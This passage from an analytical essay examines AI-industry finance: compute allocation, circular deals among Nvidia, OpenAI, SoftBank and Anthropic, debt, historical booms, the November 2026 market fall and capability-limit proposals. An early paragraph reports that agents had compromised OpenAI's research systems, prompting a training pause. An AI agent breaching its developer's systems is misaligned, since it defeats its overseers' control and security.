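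OpenAI now has far more customers, and its agents use far more compute, so the split may have moved in either direction. The boundary is also unclear because some customers use the models they rent to build their own AI. Compute allocation is one of the three measurements that Anthropic wants the public to be able to follow.

OpenAI has described how its use of research compute changed when security concerns interrupted its work. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. On 7 August, it restricted work on its Astra models because they might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra in the affected work fell by 59%, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17%, which made up for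 about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips and that the total fell by about 2%.

Profit alone could explain this, since OpenAI already had the chips and a company interested only in profit would not leave them idle. It also looks a little like an optimiser returning to its course, but OpenAI was willing to hold up its most advanced work for a time, which an agent bent on expansion would have avoided if it could.

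Anthropic's acceleration is no better as evidence of direction. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Most of the progress METR measured came before then, so it cannot show whether the company would act on his appeal. Even if Anthropic carried on at full speed, it might simply be afraid of falling behind its rivals.

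The supply of chips shows much less sign of accelerating than the research does. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. This is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, but Epoch AI expects that growth to slow too. If AI were already making chips much easier to design and produce, sales growth should be speeding up, unless something else, such as a shortage of factories, was limiting it.

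The evidence for technical feedback comes mostly from software. It does little to show whether AI investment can sustain itself, because a laboratory that doubles the pace of its research still needs chips and electricity from other companies, and none of these measurements cover who pays for those supplies.

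## Financial records of where the money comes from

An AI laboratory pays for its chips and electricity with money from customers, lenders and investors, and some of those investors also sell it the chips. This is called circular financing: a supplier funds or guarantees a customer that then buys the supplier's products. Company accounts and central-bank research show a great deal of circular financing in the AI industry, but also that the industry still depends on outside money, meaning funds from customers, lenders and investors that are not AI firms.

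### How a circular deal works

According to DW, Microsoft set the pattern when it invested $10 billion in OpenAI, which became a key customer of Microsoft's cloud business. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, then invested billions in Anthropic, which uses both companies' cloud services.

Suppose a chip maker pays £100 for new shares in a laboratory, and the laboratory spends the £100 on chips. The chip maker has its £100 back, reports £100 of sales and owns the shares.

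If the chips cost £25 to make, the chip maker has spent only £25 to get the shares. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is in roughly this position. It reported that production costs took only about a quarter of its sales in the three months to 25 October 2026. A supplier with such high margins can afford to fund customers that may fail. But if chips are scarce, it also turns away a buyer who would have paid £100 in cash, so the shares really cost it £100.

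The two companies could also agree on £120 for the same chips and £120 for the same shares. Reported sales would rise by £20, although neither company would have any more cash. Bloomberg Law's *Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules* (2026) reports that tax specialists are concerned that tax authorities may start to treat such companies as related. Related companies generally have to show that they charge each other what unrelated companies would pay.

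### The Ohio guarantee

In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's payments for a data centre in Pike County, Ohio. The developer is SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The announcement by Nvidia (2026) sets out what each company contributes:

| Company | What it provides | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| SB Energy | Builds, owns and runs the data centre | Rent from OpenAI for 20 years |
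| OpenAI | Pays the rent | An initial 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity |
| Nvidia | Guarantees payments and invests $1.5 billion in SB Energy | Exclusive right to supply the site's AI computing equipment, and a stake in SB Energy |

OpenAI was already an investor in SB Energy, so it will pay rent to a company it partly owns. Nvidia and SoftBank have both invested in OpenAI.

The guarantee covers less than the headline figure suggests. According to Nvidia's quarterly report for the period to 26 July, the guarantee applies only to defined parts of the rent and power payments, and Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults in certain ways. SB Energy will build the site in nine phases. Nvidia expects the first in its 2029 financial year, which begins in early 2028. Each completed phase adds to the amount that Nvidia guarantees, and the amount for that phase then shrinks over the 20-year lease. The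 guarantee ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

The guarantee therefore matters mainly for its effect on outsiders. A bank might hesitate to finance a building that depends on 20 years of rent from OpenAI, but might lend if Nvidia guarantees the rent. This brings outside money into the industry and leaves Nvidia with much of the risk.

Nvidia takes that risk because the site could generate very large sales. Jon Peddie Research quotes the company's estimate that each generation of equipment there could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. At Nvidia's current margin, that would yield a gross profit of roughly $112 billion to $150 billion, so a single generation could earn more than the guarantee's maximum cost. But Nvidia can't count on that profit to cover a default, because a tenant that can't pay its rent is unlikely to buy many chips.

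Earlier figures for the financing were much higher. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, says that Nvidia had considered a guarantee of about $250 billion. Francis's map of circular deals in *Is there an AI bubble?* cites July reports of $600 billion in financing between the two companies. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 the companies signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest as each gigawatt of OpenAI's new capacity was installed. Adding up announcements would therefore greatly exaggerate how much money circulates between the companies.

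Lee (2026), in *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가*, follows another part of the circle. On 1 October, SoftBank sent OpenAI the last $10 billion of an investment, using money from bonds it had issued in September. OpenAI spends such money on Nvidia's chips and on rent, some of which goes to SoftBank's energy company. Lee concludes that the money ends up back where it started, but it started with outside investors who bought SoftBank's bonds and expect SoftBank to repay them with interest.

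### Nvidia's stakes in other companies

At the end of July, Nvidia held about $99 billion of shares in other companies, up from $40 billion six months earlier. These totals combine the listed and unlisted holdings in its quarterly report. Lee's figures are about $5 billion lower for both dates because they leave out some listed shares that Nvidia cannot sell for a long time.

Part of the increase came from rising prices. Nvidia reported gains of $23.7 billion on its shareholdings over the six months, about 40% of the rise. Nvidia invests in other firms as well as its customers, such as Intel, a former rival to which it pledged $5 billion in September 2025. Francis, however, describes the whole $99 billion as stakes in Nvidia's customers.

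Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Its sales over the same nine months were about $294 billion. Even if all the money it invested had immediately come back as chip orders, that would account for only about a fifth of its sales.

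Over those nine months, Nvidia also spent $61.2 billion buying back its own shares. That money went to shareholders, who can spend it on anything. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, called returns to shareholders a "super top priority". This is some evidence that Nvidia has aims other than building more AI, because a company with only that aim would have put the money into data centres.

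AI clouds are companies that buy chips and rent out the computing power. One way Nvidia supports several of them is by promising to rent capacity on the chips it sells them. The clouds can take that capacity back whenever another customer offers more, and Nvidia may then get a share of the revenue. If no other customer appears, Nvidia pays to use chips it has just sold.

These promises are the closest thing in Nvidia's accounts to a supplier paying for its own demand. They totalled $36 billion in July, with no more than $8 billion due in any one financial year up to 2031. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds and other businesses outside the hyperscalers were $47.5 billion in the following quarter. The promises could matter a lot to a small cloud company seeking a loan, but they account for a small part of Nvidia's sales.

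### Who buys the chips

Hyperscalers accounted for more than half of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter to October, $60.1 billion of $107.6 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The other $47.5 billion came from AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses, which bought nearly three times as much as a year earlier.

The accounts show less clearly who ends up using the chips. Many of Nvidia's direct customers are manufacturers that build the chips into servers for others. Companies based in Taiwan accounted for 28% of sales in the quarter to July, but Nvidia notes that the final customer may be elsewhere. Nvidia also moved one company from the second group to the hyperscalers that quarter because the company's business had changed.

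When hyperscalers buy chips with earnings from their non-AI businesses, such as Google's advertising or Amazon's retail sales, the money comes from outside the AI industry. They also earn money by renting chips to AI laboratories, which may be paying with investors' money. A laboratory's customers may include other AI firms, such as a start-up that builds an app on its model.

Adding up AI companies' revenues overstates how much outsiders pay, even without any circular deals. Suppose an accountant pays a laboratory $20 for a month's use of its model. The laboratory pays $15 of that to a cloud company, which spends $10 on chips. The three companies report $45 of revenue between them, but only $20 came from outside. The same happens with bread, where the baker, the miller and the farmer all count part of the price of the same loaf. Nvidia's large sales to other AI firms are therefore not in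 themselves evidence of artificial demand, which depends on whether customers like the accountant are paying at the end of the chain, and how much.

### How much investment comes from other AI firms

Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) counted circular investments across the industry in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). They began with 1,246 firms, from chip makers to application developers, and collected the firms' investment deals from 2021 to 2025. They used a second database and manual checks to find out which firms also traded with each other. They found 972 investment relationships between AI firms.

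| What Frost and colleagues measured, 2021–2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Value of AI firms' investment deals that went to other AI firms | 28.7% |
| Value of investment in AI firms that came from other AI firms | 55.2% |
| Deals between AI firms that were circular, by number | 16.1% |
| Deals between AI firms that were circular, by value | 46.4% |

The paper calls an investment circular if one of the two firms also supplied the other at any time in those five years. In 64% of the circular relationships, the investor supplied the firm it invested in, as Nvidia does with OpenAI. In others, the customer invested in its supplier, or the two firms supplied each other.

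Circular deals made up about 26% of all investment in AI firms by value (55.2% × 46.4%). Based on the shares by number and by value, the average circular deal was about four and a half times as large as the average deal between AI firms that did not trade with each other.

Frost and colleagues count each deal at its full value. If a laboratory raises $10 billion, with $1 billion from a chip maker and $9 billion from pension funds, they count the whole $10 billion as coming from an AI firm. They had no data on how much each investor contributed. The 55.2% is therefore the share of investment in deals that involved an AI investor, and the share that AI firms themselves put in must be lower.

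The definition of circular is also broad. A laboratory that bought a few chips in 2021 and received an investment from the chip maker in 2025 would qualify, even if they had no dealings in between. The deals include takeovers, in which the money goes to the old shareholders and may never pay for a data centre. However, the data end in 2025, before Nvidia's share purchases rose nearly twelvefold, so the circular proportion could be higher now.

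### The arithmetic of a loop

How much circular financing can achieve depends on how much of each dollar comes back. Let $E$ be the outside money that enters the AI industry, and let $c$ be the share of each dollar spent that returns to AI firms as new funding for more spending. The firms first spend $E$, then $cE$, then $c^2E$, and so on:

$$\text{total spending} = E + cE + c^2E + \dots = \frac{E}{1-c}$$

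This is the same sum as in the growth models, except that what comes back is funding instead of output. The total depends heavily on $c$:

| Share that comes back ($c$) | Total spending from $100 billion of outside money |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 billion |
| 0.2 | $125 billion |
| 0.5 | $200 billion |
| 0.9 | $1,000 billion |

As long as $c$ is below 1, total spending is a fixed multiple of the outside money, and without outside money, spending eventually stops. For the loop to sustain itself, $c$ would have to reach 1, meaning that no money left the industry. But builders buy groceries with their wages, governments collect taxes, power companies buy gas and Nvidia buys back its shares. This money leaves the industry and returns only if the people who receive it choose to spend it on AI or invest it there, in which case it counts as new outside money.

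When $c$ is high, the loss of outside money can go unnoticed for a while. If outsiders stopped paying and $c$ were 0.9, spending would fall by only 10% each round and would still be nearly half its original level after seven rounds, compared with less than 1% if $c$ were 0.5. A loop also magnifies both increases and decreases in outside money. When $c$ is 0.5, a $10 billion fall in outside money eventually reduces total spending by $20 billion.

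Nvidia's accounts give a rough idea of $c$ for one part of the industry. Nvidia spent about 20 cents on other companies' shares for each dollar of sales. If the companies it invested in spent all of that money on Nvidia's chips, $c$ for this loop would be 0.2, and each $100 from other sources would lead to $125 of sales in total. The true figure is probably lower, because those companies also pay staff and rent, and some of the money went to the shares' previous owners. For the whole industry, $c$ could be higher, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google also invest in their customers.

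The BIS figure of 55.2% is a share of the investment that AI firms receive, so it can't be used for $c$, which is a share of what they spend. Setting $c$ to 0.552 would imply that each outside dollar led to $2.23 of spending. Suppose a laboratory raises $100 million from investors, including $55 million from AI firms, earns another $300 million from customers and spends the whole $400 million. AI firms provided 55% of its investment but paid for only about 14% of its spending.

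The BIS figure also does not distinguish money circulating among AI firms from money that has just come in from outside. If Google invests $1 billion of its advertising revenue in Anthropic, the deal counts as investment by one AI firm in another. But the money came from shops and airlines that bought advertisements, so it belongs in $E$. An industry could therefore get all its investment from AI firms and still depend completely on outside money.

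### Loans from outsiders

The outside money increasingly comes from lenders. In its early stages, AI development relied largely on companies' internal funds, according to Quartz's (2026) account of the BIS's annual report. Since then, companies' plans have outgrown what they can pay for themselves. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) predicted that firms would have to turn from cash flow to debt, with private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) playing a fast-growing role. By October, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) found that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were financing a rising share of AI infrastructure.

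Lee cites Morgan Stanley's count of about $450 billion in AI-related bond sales by early September, twice the total for all of 2025. Nvidia borrowed $25 billion in June. It has also announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and three other financial firms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure, but they have not yet signed final agreements.

Loans count as outside money in the formula, but unlike customers' payments, they must be repaid with interest. If the industry borrows $100 billion for ten years at 6%, compounded yearly and all due at the end, it will owe $179 billion. Borrowing lets the industry build before its customers arrive, but increases the amount that those customers, or new lenders, must eventually provide.

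In an off-balance-sheet arrangement, a separate company might borrow $10 billion to build a data centre and lease it long-term to a technology firm. The debt appears in the separate company's accounts, although the lender depends on the technology firm's rent. Semafor's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion backstop for OpenAI data center* (2026) quotes Morgan Stanley analysts who say such arrangements make it "increasingly difficult for investors to assess companies' total potential leverage", meaning how much they could owe.

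Central bankers became more worried during 2026. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues thought the risks to the economy and the financial system looked moderate, but warned that the boom could last only if AI firms met high earnings expectations. In June, the BIS's annual report warned that a bust could disrupt credit markets as badly as the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026). One of the BIS's concerns was that borrowers might pledge the same asset more than once. If two lenders each believe they can seize the same $1 billion of chips, at least one has a much riskier loan than it thinks. Lee reports that in September the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that circular structures in AI finance could increase losses.

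These warnings are good evidence that the industry relies on outside lenders, because a bust could not hurt credit markets if AI firms had borrowed only from one another. They are weaker evidence that a bust is likely.

### Spending against revenue

Lenders get their money back only if AI brings in enough revenue, and AI companies have promised to spend far more than they now earn. Francis reports from Anthropic's amended filing for its stock-market listing that the company has $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute. Its revenue in the latest quarter was $17.0 billion. At that rate, its revenue would take about 13 years to cover these commitments, even if it spent nothing on anything else.

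The comparison is too harsh, because the payments are spread over many years and revenue may grow. About half of the $895 billion is due before the end of 2030, or roughly $110 billion a year. Anthropic's current revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. If it earned $68 billion in the first of four years and revenue then grew 35% a year, its four-year revenue would total about $451 billion, just enough to cover that half of its commitments. To pay its staff and other costs as well, it would have to grow faster or raise more money.

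Fast-growing companies often manage 35% growth for a few years, so the commitments are not obviously reckless, but they leave little room for slower growth. They also affect Anthropic's suppliers, which expect to receive the money it has promised to spend. A cloud company that builds a data centre to serve Anthropic still has to pay for it if Anthropic's customers do not appear.

Francis also reports an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the AI industry would need to bring in $6 trillion a year by 2031 to sustain the current pace of building. Bain estimates that today's uses would bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion, or 20% to 30% of that amount. The rest would have to come from products that hardly exist yet.

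Such estimates depend on guesses about prices and products, and one made in 2021 would probably have missed most of what people now use AI for. Bain's gap is therefore poor evidence that the revenue will never arrive. It is much better evidence that today's customers are not paying enough to fund construction at its current pace, and that investors and lenders are covering the difference because they expect new customers later.

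### Real demand or demand that suppliers pay for

Circular deals may be ordinary supplier finance. Car makers often lend people the money to buy their cars, and these loans aren't evidence that the buyers didn't want a car. Frost and colleagues explain that a supplier may be a sensible lender because it can observe how heavily a customer uses its products and how quickly the customer's business is growing, while a bank has to rely on what the customer reports. A customer may also fund a supplier to secure scarce parts.

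The less flattering interpretation is that suppliers are paying for demand that would not otherwise exist. James Kisner, an analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, said a real cynic could accuse Nvidia of "just generating their own demand". He also described Nvidia as "double exposed", because a fall in AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its shares in its customers. Before the crash of 2000, equipment makers similarly lent heavily to the telephone companies that were their customers.

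When a supplier lends a customer money to buy its products, the accounts look the same on the day of the sale whether or not the customer will be able to repay the loan. Suppose a chip maker lends a cloud company £100 to buy chips. If the cloud company's customers later pay it £130, it repays the loan and the deal looks like normal business. If they pay it only £40, the chip maker has reported £100 of sales that its customer could not afford.

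Nvidia's records support the ordinary interpretation for most of its sales. Hyperscalers buy more than half of its data-centre chips, and they can pay for them from their own large businesses. The shares Nvidia buys are worth only a fifth of its sales. Its chips have probably been scarce, in which case it has had little need to invent customers. In the quarter to October, it increased its commitments to its own suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, which would be very expensive if it were only pretending that there was demand. But this shows only that Nvidia believes in future demand, and it could be wrong.

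The less flattering interpretation is more plausible for the customers that need Nvidia's help to borrow. Kress told analysts that Nvidia's credit guarantees had reached $118 billion, nearly all of it for the Ohio site. If lenders had been willing to rely on OpenAI's rent alone, OpenAI would not have needed the guarantee. OpenAI's demand for computing power is real, since it has many users, but the guarantee probably lets it build sooner, or on a larger scale, than outside lenders would have allowed without it.

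Later accounts should help to settle the question. Nvidia's promises to rent capacity from AI clouds fell from $36 billion in July to $32 billion in October. That is mildly encouraging because the promises shrink when other customers take the capacity, but they also shrink when Nvidia uses it for its own research. A clearer sign would be OpenAI earning a credit rating good enough to end the Ohio guarantee, because outsiders would then be carrying the risk without Nvidia's help.

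## Past booms and the market fall of November 2026

The AI industry depends on outside money, so how it behaves when money is scarce is good evidence of its aims. If it pursued expansion for its own sake, it would resume building before building looked profitable again. Investors gave up on British railways in the 1840s and on American telecoms companies around 2000, and enough time has passed to know what happened next. In November 2026, investors sold AI shares heavily, just after American voters had turned against data centres.

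### British railways in the 1840s

Several of Britain's early railways paid dividends of about 10% a year when government bonds paid about 3%, so investors wanted more railways. Each new line also brought traffic to the lines it joined, which is a form of feedback. Buyers could often put down a tenth of a share's price and pay the rest in instalments as the line was built. Someone with £100 could put down deposits on £1,000 of shares. If the shares rose 10%, she could sell them and double her money, but if she kept them, she owed another £900.

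Railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and August 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their peak value by 1850. The Bank of England raised its lending rate in October 1845, and a financial crisis followed a poor harvest in 1847. Many shareholders had to sell some shares to pay the instalments on others.

The railways had also cost too much for the traffic they carried. Between 1843 and 1850, the capital invested in them rose from roughly £65 million to £240 million, while their yearly revenue rose from roughly £5 million to £13 million. Yearly revenue per £100 of capital, before running costs, therefore fell from nearly £8 to little more than £5. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argues in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010) that investors could have predicted this from reliable figures they had.

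Railway construction kept growing for about two years after share prices peaked, because companies already had Parliament's permission to build and shareholders were legally required to pay their instalments. Spending reached about £44 million in 1847, around 7% of national income. The number of new projects is a better guide to the harm done by the fall in prices than the number of men digging in 1847. Parliament authorised about 4,500 miles of line in 1846 and fewer than 20 in 1849.

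George Hudson, who controlled a large part of the railway network, kept expanding for longer than profits justified. He attracted money by paying dividends out of capital, handing investors' own money back to them as if it were profit. When dividends fell, shareholders investigated, and he lost his chairmanships in 1849. The people who supplied the money did not want expansion for its own sake, even if Hudson did.

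Companies never built about a third of the railway lines that Parliament had authorised, but the network still grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to more than 6,000 in 1850, and trains still use much of it. Building picked up again in the 1850s, but only when returns improved and investors again expected to make money. By 1870 the network had more than doubled. Some contractors took shares as payment, so suppliers were funding their own customers, until the bank Overend Gurney failed in 1866 and one of the largest contractors, Samuel Morton Peto, failed too.

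### Telecoms around 2000

A 1996 law opened America's local telephone markets to competition, and telecoms companies invested more than $500 billion over the next five years, mostly with borrowed money. Many investors believed a claim from the network company WorldCom that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Traffic was really doubling about once a year. Over three years, the first rate would multiply traffic by about 2,000 and the second by eight. Better equipment also let each optical fibre carry many times more data, so the same traffic needed less fibre.

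Equipment makers lent heavily to their own customers. By 2000, Lucent, the largest American maker, had promised customers about $8 billion in financing, nearly a quarter of its yearly sales. In 1998 it had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one customer, Winstar, a young company that connected offices by radio. In April 2001 Lucent refused Winstar a further payment and Winstar went bankrupt, so Lucent lost a customer as well as a borrower. Nvidia's $118 billion of guarantees also equal about a quarter of its yearly sales at the latest rate, although most of that exposure will build up only as the Ohio site opens.

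The boom ended when lenders and shareholders stopped supplying money. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had raised interest rates to 6.5% by May 2000, and new telephone companies couldn't pay their debts because they had too few customers. The Nasdaq, a stock index dominated by technology companies, lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. By 2003 telecoms companies had cut their capital spending by about half.

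Common estimates in 2001 were that less than 5% of the new fibre carried any traffic. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under several oceans, listed $22.4 billion in assets when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. A new owner later paid $250 million for 61.5% of the company, a price that valued the whole company at about $407 million, or less than 2% of the assets it had listed.

Croucher (2026) recalls in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that demand eventually caught up and the networks were used, although many of the companies that built them failed. The fibre was still usable when customers arrived, whereas AI chips may be obsolete within a few years. The damage to the wider economy was limited. According to 鲍, in *Apollo首席经济学家：AI烧钱速度创历史之最，警惕“次贷危机式”逆转冲击*, telecoms investment peaked at about 1.2% of American GDP, and the recession that followed was the mildest since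 the Second World War.

Most companies with empty fibre stopped laying cable and waited for traffic, whereas an industry bent on laying cable would have continued for as long as it had the means.

### The fall of November 2026

Investors were worried about AI well before November. Data-centre shares fell in mid-October after a Barclays downgrade and a warning about AI spending from the research firm Gartner (Kobie, 2026, *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom*). At the end of the month, Alphabet's shares fell 13% when it reported $51.4 billion of capital expenditure and negative free cash flow (Subhani, 2026, *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*). Negative free cash flow means that Alphabet spent more on running its business and buying new assets than the business brought in.

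On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress after promising tougher rules for AI, and voters across the country backed limits on data centres. Shares rose the next day, but on 5 November the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Chip makers did worst. At one point that day the memory maker Micron and Nvidia's rival AMD were both down about 14%, while Microsoft was down 2.8% (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*).

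Nvidia reported that its quarterly revenue had more than doubled from a year earlier, but its shares kept falling.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after the largest stock-market flotation ever, which raised more than $93 billion. Investors had hoped the flotation would lift the market. The shares gained 17% on the first day and lost more than 8% on the second, when almost everything else fell too. The Nasdaq ended that week down 10%, its worst week since March 2020, according to NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). Its member companies had lost more than $4 trillion in market value.

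Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November. The company's shares had closed at $173.73 the day before he resigned and had since fallen as low as $125, but they rose 30% on the day he returned (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*). The rest of the industry did not recover with Nvidia. Two days later Amazon lost another 3% and Oracle 5%, and Anthropic was trading around its original price of $80.

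### Why shares fell

People have offered four explanations for the market fall, with different implications for building. If investors feared regulation, companies might build elsewhere, but if investors doubted that AI would earn enough, it was unclear whether companies should build at all.

Donald Trump blamed the market fall on the Democrats' election victory two days earlier. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, by MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), calls this a rewriting of history, because AI shares had already fallen sharply before the election. MacCarthy and Klaus blame weak revenue instead. Gartner had estimated on 14 October that through 2030 the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue.

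They are right that the trouble started earlier, but the elections may still have had an effect. Investors could have doubted AI's revenue in October and then learned in November that AI would also be harder to build. The companies' results did not get worse in November. Croucher points out that chip makers' earnings contained no bad surprises, and that even the European Central Bank accepts that hyperscalers' earnings have broadly kept up with expectations. Investors must have changed their expectations for later years, which current earnings cannot confirm or refute.

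More expensive credit fits the timing better. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September for the first time in over three years, and most hyperscalers now need to borrow. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) shows that AI companies' new debt worldwide fell 80%, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Most of that drop came before the September rate rise, so lenders may have been worried about repayment as well as interest rates. Comparing two months can also mislead, because one company borrowing early can raise June's total and lower September's.

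Nvidia's crisis explains much of the fall in its own shares, which dropped after Huang left and jumped when he came back. Such a clean test of a suspected cause is unusual in finance. But the crisis cannot explain why cloud companies' shares were already falling in October, or why they kept falling after Huang returned.

The pattern of losses on 5 November is limited evidence of what caused the fall. Chip makers fell much further than Microsoft, which would make sense if investors expected companies to build fewer data centres, since a hyperscaler that builds less at least keeps its cash. But a strict Congress, high interest rates or disappointing revenue could each have led investors to expect less building. Most likely, credit problems and doubts about revenue weakened the market, the elections made both worse, and Nvidia's crisis deepened the fall in the third week of November.

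### What happened to building plans

As of early December, no hyperscaler appears to have announced a cut in its building plans since the market fall, and none appears to have raised them.

Before the market fell, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expected to spend more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times what they spent two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). On 28 October, Microsoft's finance chief predicted capital spending of about $170 billion for the company's 2027 financial year, with faster growth in the second half (金融界, 2026, *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长 全年资本支出约为1700亿美元*). Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon signalled that week that they would keep spending, although investors were already selling (Kitson, 2026, *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*).

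After the elections, the forecasts changed more than the plans. Dan Ives, an analyst usually optimistic about technology, had expected growth in the industry's capital expenditure to peak in 2028 or 2029, but now expected it to peak in 2027. He thought at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States would never open. He still expected spending to pass $1 trillion in 2027. Spending can keep rising while its growth slows. If a company spends £100 million one year, £150 million the next and £165 million the year after, its spending rises each year even though growth falls from 50% to 10%.

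Forecasts of AI spending deserve little trust. In September 2025 analysts expected the five largest builders to spend $465 billion in 2026. By October 2026 the figure had risen to $892 billion, as Slok, van Steenis and colleagues (2026) show in *The macro implications of the AI investment boom*. Since the earlier forecast was too low by almost half, a small cut to forecasts in a bad week is weak evidence about spending in 2028. Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* gives a consensus forecast of about $2 trillion by 2030, with growth slowing sharply in 2027.

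The clearest change of policy came from Nvidia, which now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about funding its customers and backing their loans. That could matter a great deal to smaller AI clouds. Some were already in trouble before November. iNews24's *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어* (2026) reported in October that developers or officials had delayed, withdrawn or refused at least 47 large American data-centre projects during the year. It also reported that SoftBank's SB Energy, the developer of the Ohio site, had postponed or shelved its stock-market listing. Even so, *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an industry estimate that data-centre capacity will double in 2027.

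AI companies have kept building in the three weeks since investors sold, but this is no evidence that they want expansion for its own sake. Two years after railway share prices peaked, railway companies were spending more than ever on lines they had already committed to build. Hyperscalers have also signed contracts for chips, power and buildings, and they usually revise their spending plans when they report results, which they will next do in early 2027.

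Another reason November cannot settle the matter is that customers did not leave when money became more expensive and permission harder to get. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that companies that rent out chips said they had buyers lined up for years. Micron had already sold three-quarters of what it could make in 2027. With demand that strong, even companies that wanted only profit would keep building, so a fall in demand would be a better test.

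### Votes against data centres

Investors sell when they expect to lose money, but voters can stop even a profitable data centre, so a vote tests how the industry responds to a deliberate check. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states on 3 November. The measures would restrict construction in various ways, and the industry won only one vote, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026).

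Statewide limits are harder to avoid than a ban in one town. Texas and New York had halted new AI data centres by late October, according to MacCarthy. MacCarthy and Klaus cite an estimate that 41% of planned capacity is in states that back a pause. The day after the elections, Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said every hyperscaler was now asking whether to build outside the United States.

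Both an optimiser and an ordinary business would look for sites abroad if they couldn't build at home. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how much extra cost companies will accept to keep building. If a company built a data centre abroad even though the location made it unprofitable, that would be evidence of an aim other than profit. Meta's president described foreign sites as a hedge for enormous investments, which suggests the company is trying to protect its return.

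MacCarthy and Klaus repeat a suggestion by the analyst Paul Kedrosky that the backlash might help AI companies by keeping them from overbuilding. If companies planned 1,000 new data centres and customers could support only 100, the voters' restrictions would prevent some of the waste. In the trap that Alexander described, a firm that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, so a rule that stops all of them could leave each one better off. But American voters can restrict only what companies build in America, so the pressure to keep up remains if a rival can build in another country.

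### Proposals to limit capability

The other deliberate check came from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

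They suggest judging capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. If that chance rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. A limit on capability would therefore set a minimum allowed perplexity.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could make a model more capable without breaking the limit by using reinforcement learning to train it to complete tasks while leaving its text prediction unchanged. This is a serious objection to using perplexity, but it does not rule out an agreement based on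 a better measure.

A paperclip maximiser would suggest a limit on paperclips only if the suggestion helped it make more of them later. The proposal is therefore some evidence that the people in charge of OpenAI care about something besides expansion. The evidence is weak, because a proposal commits nobody until it is signed, and a leading company could gain from rules that hold back its rivals. The timing is also suspicious, because slowing down is easier to recommend when money is already hard to raise. However, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown in September, two months before the crash.

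Even a binding agreement might not slow construction much. It would limit how capable the best model can be, but companies could still build data centres to run that model for more customers. A million people who each want an AI agent working all day would need a great deal of compute, however capable the agent is.

### Few cases and many causes

How AI compares in size with earlier booms depends on the measure. The averages in this table come from Slok and colleagues, and the peaks come from Parekh.

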